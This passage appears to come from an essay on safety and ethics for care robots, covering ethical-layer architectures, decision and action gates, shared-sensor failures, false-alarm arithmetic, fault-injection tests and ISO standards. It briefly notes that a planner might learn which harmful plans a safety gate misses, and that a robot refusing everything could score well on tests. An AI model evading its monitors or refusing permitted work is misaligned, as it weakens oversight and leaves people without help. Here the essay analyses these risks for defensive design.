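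Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that this argument covers far too much. If the potential for harm were enough, industrial robots would need moral reasoning, and if harm includes the misuse of personal data, so would phones, fridges and kettles. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, or by limiting where people use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

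They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to behave safely, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. It works in life-and-death situations, but the human operator makes the decision.

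Another objection is that the right action is often unclear. If an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it may harm their health, but refusing limits their freedom. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue.

The comparison with kettles is weaker than it looks, because a kettle has no options to choose between and moral reasoning could not change what it does. Limiting the setting also works better in a fenced factory than in a home, where children, visitors and pets come and go. AlphaGo, one of the paper's own examples, can make unpredictable moves without harm because they stay within a board game, but a robot carrying hot tea is not confined in this way. A designer who gives the robot no rule about the wine has in effect decided that it will always fetch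 the glass.

However, van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a strong answer to the medicine case. The dilemma arises largely because the robot can reach only one supervisor, through one connection. Most such dilemmas would be prevented by a second connection, a longer list of people who can approve a dose, or a locked dispenser holding one emergency dose that a doctor has approved in advance. These measures also need less testing than a robot that weighs a patient's pain against the need for permission.

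Neither side has measured how often robots meet situations that careful design would not have covered. Until somebody does, it makes sense to ask the following questions about each harm separately.

1. Can a change to the robot or the room remove the hazard? A lid on the cup prevents most scalds.
2. Can the robot do without the task? A nurse could hand out the medicine while the robot brings the water.
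3. Can a person make the decision in time? This works for a dose of painkiller if someone is reachable, but not for a child running towards the arm.
4. Can the designers write down the right response in advance? A ban on taking pictures in the washroom needs no weighing of norms.

The robot needs to weigh norms for itself only if the answer to all four questions is no. That could happen if it finds one resident on the floor while helping another to stand. Even Vanderelst and Winfield, who built robots with explicit ethical rules, favour rules for a narrow job. They point out that it is easier to say what makes a good driver than what makes a good person.

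Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would also drop the word "moral" in favor of "safe robots", because "moral" may lead people to believe that a robot cares about them. They object to machines that reason about ethics without a person's involvement, so their objection doesn't apply to most speed limits, fixed prohibitions or requests for permission.

### Finding the stages where a check can work

For each remaining harm, the designer needs the earliest stage with enough information to recognise it and the latest stage with enough time to prevent it. A check can succeed only if

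time until the harm > time to recognise it + time to decide + time to respond

A robot's response time includes its physical movement. An arm that takes 0.9 seconds to stop without spilling a drink needs a warning at least 0.9 seconds before a collision, plus the time to sense and decide.

| Harm | Earliest stage that can recognise it | Latest stage that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes a painkiller that nobody approved | Checking the instruction | Movement, before the gripper releases the tablet |
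| The robot carries hot tea past a child | Checking the plan, if it includes the route | Movement, while the robot can still slow down without spilling |
| The box holds the wrong tablets | During the task, when the robot reads the label | Movement, before the gripper releases the tablet |
| The patient rolls into the path of the arm | Movement | Movement |
| The patient stays in pain because the robot does nothing | Recognising the situation | Choosing an action |
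| A glass slips from the gripper and breaks | Movement, when it starts to slip | Checking the plan, by choosing a plastic cup |

When a check would work at several stages, it is usually worth checking at both the earliest and the latest. For the unapproved painkiller, the robot should check for permission when the patient asks and again before it lets go of the tablet, because the supervisor may have called back in the meantime with an approval or a warning.

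No stage of action selection offers a workable way to prevent harm from the dropped glass, because the glass reaches the floor in under half a second and the robot cannot recognise the slip before it begins. A faster gate would not help much, so the designer should return to the first of the four questions and replace the glass. Whenever a robot recognises a harm too late, the designer has to make the robot slower, give it an earlier source of information, or take the task away.

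A gate cannot prevent the harm in the fifth row, because there is no action to block. The robot needs a component that can start an action, such as the part of the ethical layer that generates new options.

Some harms also build up over many actions that are each acceptable. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give the example of an AI tutor that explains well at first but drifts into explanations that are too advanced or repetitive. Their remedy is a second model that monitors the whole interaction and can filter or redirect the first model's actions. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, but they say it gives no absolute guarantee.

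Scheutz describes a similar gradual harm in care, in which a patient becomes attached to a helpful robot that cannot return the feeling. No check on a single movement would detect this. A designer could have a person review the robot's record every week, which is slow but still early enough for a harm that takes months to develop.

### One module or capacities throughout the robot

Once the designer knows where checks could work, they decide whether to put the moral reasoning in one separate module or spread it through the robot's software. Vanderelst and Winfield give five reasons for a separate ethical layer.

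- Standardisation. Engineers can use the same structure on many robots and need not invent a new one for each controller.
- Fail-safe checking. The layer examines behaviour just before the robot carries it out, so it can catch mistakes from anywhere else in the controller.
- Verifiability. Engineers can inspect the layer, and perhaps prove things about it, without analysing the whole robot.
- Adaptability. A robot can switch to a different version of the layer for another user or another kind of work.
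- Accountability. The layer has all the data behind its decisions, so it can justify them to people and produce a report after a failure.

They accept that engineers could distribute the same functions through the controller, and think animals' brains probably work that way. They argue for separating the functions because that makes them easier to build and check.

Scheutz wants moral capacities to be deeply integrated into the robot's architecture. Integration lets a moral check use information in the component that produces it. For example, the software that runs a script has access to the next step and its purpose. A module at the end of action selection may receive only a speed and the coordinates of the patient's mouth, which don't show whether the gripper is holding a tablet or a spoon.

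The ethical layer avoids some of this problem by simulating the robot's own controller, but this weakens the argument from standardisation because each kind of robot needs its own simulated controller. Engineers also have to update the simulation whenever they change the real controller, or the layer will predict the behaviour of the old version.

Verifiability is the strongest of the five reasons. When the layer unexpectedly sent the robot to help the person further from danger, Vanderelst and Winfield took this as a sign that such software needs formal verification, which is easier when the layer is separate. But someone still has to choose the right property to verify. The faulty layer would have passed verification that the robot always picks the highest-scoring action.

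### A decision gate and an action gate

A newer proposal, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines separation with checks at more than one stage. Every plan and command would pass through a safety system that the robot's main software cannot bypass. The safety system has a group of monitors and two gates.

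The monitors assess what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do. They look for physical dangers, actions that make no sense in context, and behaviour that people nearby would find unpredictable or contrary to their wishes. The decision gate uses these assessments to approve a plan, send it back or ask the user a question. The action gate checks the commands sent to the motors and changes them if necessary, even when the decision gate has approved the plan.

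Each gate covers a weakness of the other. A filter on movement cannot detect that handing someone a knife is a bad idea, and a check on the plan is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues argue that training a model to be safe cannot replace either gate, because recordings of robots rarely contain catastrophes and, with training alone, nothing stops the model if it goes wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

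They ask for two kinds of modularity. The safety system should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. Inside the safety system, each part should have its own job, so that engineers can test or replace it without retraining the rest.

The filter KNOWS uses the control model's internal activity to identify the arm's target. A filter fully independent of the model could not do this and would need another way to identify the target. But if the model reaches for the wrong object, KNOWS may stop protecting that object.

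Kim and colleagues call their architecture necessary, but their paper contains worked examples and no experiments. The examples make a good case that one mechanism is not enough. They do not rule out other combinations, such as applying norms throughout the planner and adding a single separate check before commands reach the motors.

That combination may be the best starting point for a care robot. If the planner accounts for the norms, it will propose fewer plans that the gate has to reject. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that the robot's main software could learn to avoid proposals that the gates would block. But a planner that learns from rejections may also learn which harmful plans the gate fails to detect, a risk they do not discuss. Engineers should therefore keep some test hazards out of the planner's training.

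### When all the gates use the same camera

A separate module does not help if it receives the same wrong facts as the rest of the robot. If the robot's camera software mistakes a sleeping child for a pile of blankets, the planner, the ethical layer and the final filter may all accept a path across the bed. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments could not test for this, because an external tracking system supplied the positions of both robots.

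The objection applies equally to moral capacities spread through the robot, which would use the same camera, so it does not favour either design. But it greatly reduces the benefit of adding gates. The following example uses three gates.

| Gate | Hazards it catches | Harmless actions it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| On the instruction | 80% | 2% |
| On the plan | 70% | 3% |
| On the movement | 90% | 1% |

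Suppose the robot meets 1,000 hazards and each gate makes its errors independently. The number that get past all three is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 6

Now suppose that in 5% of cases, a shared perception error defeats all three gates, and that the rates in the table hold for the rest. The robot misses all 50 hazards affected by the error and 0.6% of the other 950:

50 + 950 × 0.006 ≈ 56

The shared error raises the number of misses more than ninefold. It would be easy to overlook, because testing each gate separately would still give catch rates of 76%, 67% and 86%, which seem compatible with very few misses overall.

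| Design, with the shared error | Hazards missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The movement gate alone | 145 |
| All three gates | 56 |
| A fourth gate that catches 80% but uses the same camera | 51 |
| Three gates and a second sensor that halves the shared error | 31 |

The fourth gate prevents only five more harms, while the second sensor prevents 25. Kim and colleagues recommend adding sensors to check what the robot perceives. The second sensor should fail for different reasons from the camera, such as a laser scanner or a pressure mat on the bed, which still work in the dark when a second camera would fail too.

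Some morally relevant facts have no obvious second sensor that could confirm them. A laser scanner cannot measure pain or detect whether the supervisor agreed. To check such facts, the robot can ask the patient or look up a record that it did not write.

A second opinion from another AI model may help less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can share training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes. They call for ways to measure how much two models' errors depend on each other.

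### How harmless actions add up to many refusals

Adding gates also adds false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the three gates would together block

10,000 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) ≈ 589

If a robot attempted 200 harmless actions a day, the gates would block about 12 of them. If the gates tended to block the same actions, the total could fall to 300, the number the plan gate blocks by itself.

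Some of these false alarms are more harmful than others. If the gates' errors are independent, the instruction gate blocks 200 actions, the plan gate another 294 and the movement gate about 95. A needless question at the start is a nuisance, but a needless stop when a patient is halfway out of bed could hurt them. Reducing the movement gate's false alarms therefore deserves the most effort.

A designer could block an action only when at least two gates reject it. If the gates' errors are independent, this would cut the number of harmless actions blocked from 589 to about 11, but raise the number of hazards missed from 6 to 98. This rule is also impractical when the gates act at different times, because the instruction gate has to respond before there is a movement for the movement gate to check. The instruction gate could instead flag a suspicious instruction so that the later gates apply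 stricter limits.

Kim and colleagues propose a form of this coordination. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper. In their design, the monitors instead set a zone around the child that the robot may not enter and that moves with the child. The zone's radius is 1 metre because the pan is hot. It would be 0.3 metres if the only danger were a collision.

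The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it out of that zone. The robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down further away. If no path avoids the zone, the decision gate rejects the plan or refers it to a person. This avoids needless stops, but it depends on locating the child correctly, and nobody has tested it on a robot.

### Inserting faults at each stage

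Ordinary tests mostly show what a robot does when its parts work. Engineers have to cause failures deliberately to find out whether one gate can make up for another's failure.

| Stage | Fault to insert | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the situation | Cover a camera, or label the bedroom as a kitchen | The robot detects the conflict with another sensor and applies the stricter norms |
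| Checking the instruction | Tell the robot falsely that the supervisor has agreed | It tries to confirm this before it gives the medicine |
| Checking the plan | Delete the child from the map | The movement gate still keeps the tea away from the child |
| Predicting consequences | Make the simulator assume that people always stop for the robot | The robot slows down when a person keeps walking |
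| Choosing an action | Make every available option break a norm | It uses a tested fallback action and calls for help |
| Moving | Freeze the data on people's positions | It stops relying on the data once they expire |
| Changing course | Cut the connection during a call | It tries another route and records the failed call |
| Inside a learned model | Replace the model's output with harmful commands | The action gate stops every one |

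The last test checks whether the model can bypass the action gate. Engineers should run it on the physical robot, with soft dummies in place of people, because commands may take a different path in a simulator.

Testers should also introduce each fault while a real hazard is present. Covering the camera in an empty room shows only that the robot can handle a dark image. If the fault lets the hazard past every gate, the designer has found a single point of failure.

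### Measuring the gates alone and together

Engineers should run each gate on the same set of hazards, record which hazards it misses, and then run all the gates together. If the gates' errors were independent, the joint miss rate would equal the product of the individual miss rates. A much higher joint rate means the gates share a weakness.

A test of 100 hazards can be enough for this comparison. If the illustrative gates' errors are independent, the gates should miss at most one hazard, and the chance of four or more misses is only about 0.3%. With the 5% shared error, about four tests in five would produce at least four misses. Measuring a low miss rate precisely takes far more hazards than detecting that the rate is well above what independent errors would produce.

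Even if two gates don't share a camera, the second may catch a smaller share of hazards in sequence than it does alone. The instruction gate removes the obvious hazards, such as an order to throw a knife, so the plan gate receives mostly difficult ones. A plan gate that catches 70% of all hazards might catch only 40% of those that remain. Engineers should therefore also measure each gate on the cases that reach it.

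The test set also needs many harmless actions, including ones that look dangerous, such as passing a blanket to a parent who is holding a baby. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that stacking many checks can slow a system and annoy its users, and that the result is only as reliable as the individual checks. Many of these checks are learned models that make mistakes.

### Timing the chain and testing the fallbacks

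Testing each gate separately can also miss the total delay. Suppose a camera image takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, a hazard detector takes 200, a decision gate takes 1,000 and braking takes 400. The whole response takes 1.65 seconds, and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.3 metres in that time. If a fast action gate works directly from distance measurements, with the same camera delay and braking time, the response takes 0.45 seconds and the person covers 0.63 metres.

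The fast gate must therefore never wait for the slower decision gate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fast gate make cautious adjustments, such as slowing the arm, while the decision gate finishes its evaluation. Engineers should time the chain when the robot's computer is busy and the network is slow. They should record the longest delays as well as the average, because a chain that averages half a second could still take five seconds for one response in a thousand.

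Engineers should test each fallback action separately. They should trigger it at the worst moments, such as halfway through turning a patient over, and then make it difficult to carry out, for example by cutting the connection to the person who is supposed to take over.

Any injury that a fallback causes should count as a harm in the results, and so should leaving the patient in pain. Otherwise a robot that refuses everything and stands still will get an excellent score.

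### What the safety standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two safety standards relevant to such robots. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers robots that fetch things, carry people or support their movements. Manufacturers have to identify the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must pay particular attention to wrong decisions by the robot and to people or pets that suddenly jump in front of it.

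BSI's *Robots at your service*, a guide from the UK's national standards body, explains that a robot should be unlikely to make a wrong decision and unlikely to hurt anyone if it does. For instance, a robot that carries people should make sure its passenger is sitting correctly before it moves. A companion document to the standard describes test methods, which according to BSI cover the reliability of autonomous decisions. However, ISO lets the manufacturer choose the tests based on its own risk assessment, so a hazard the manufacturer overlooks may never be tested.

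ISO reviewed the 2014 edition in 2020 and kept it in force. In June 2026, ISO listed a replacement as awaiting final approval. The draft released for comment, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a separate section on autonomous decisions and actions, with headings for safe design, protective measures, user information and testing. The draft also covers mental stress, cybersecurity and data privacy. Its stated scope is limited primarily to human safety, whereas the 2014 edition extends to pets and property where appropriate.

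ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, including fault detection, stopping times and distances, speed limits, contact force and cybersecurity, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation. Part 1 assumes a workplace closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult, and excludes healthcare, service and household robots.

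The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a particular application as collaborative, not a robot in isolation. Moral gates also need to be verified in each application, because a gate's catch rate in a quiet flat with one resident is weak evidence of its catch rate on a ward with 12 patients and their visitors.

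Neither standard would settle the medicine case. ISO 13482 excludes medical applications, so it may not cover a robot that hands over prescription painkillers. BSI's guide states that the standard does not cover ethical issues. Compliance is also voluntary, although a court could use the standard as a benchmark after an accident.

ISO 13482 defines a safe state as one in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". The definition is reasonable for a machine that might crush someone's hand, but a robot that stands motionless beside a patient in severe pain also meets it. The designer therefore has to set a separate limit on how long the robot may leave someone without help.
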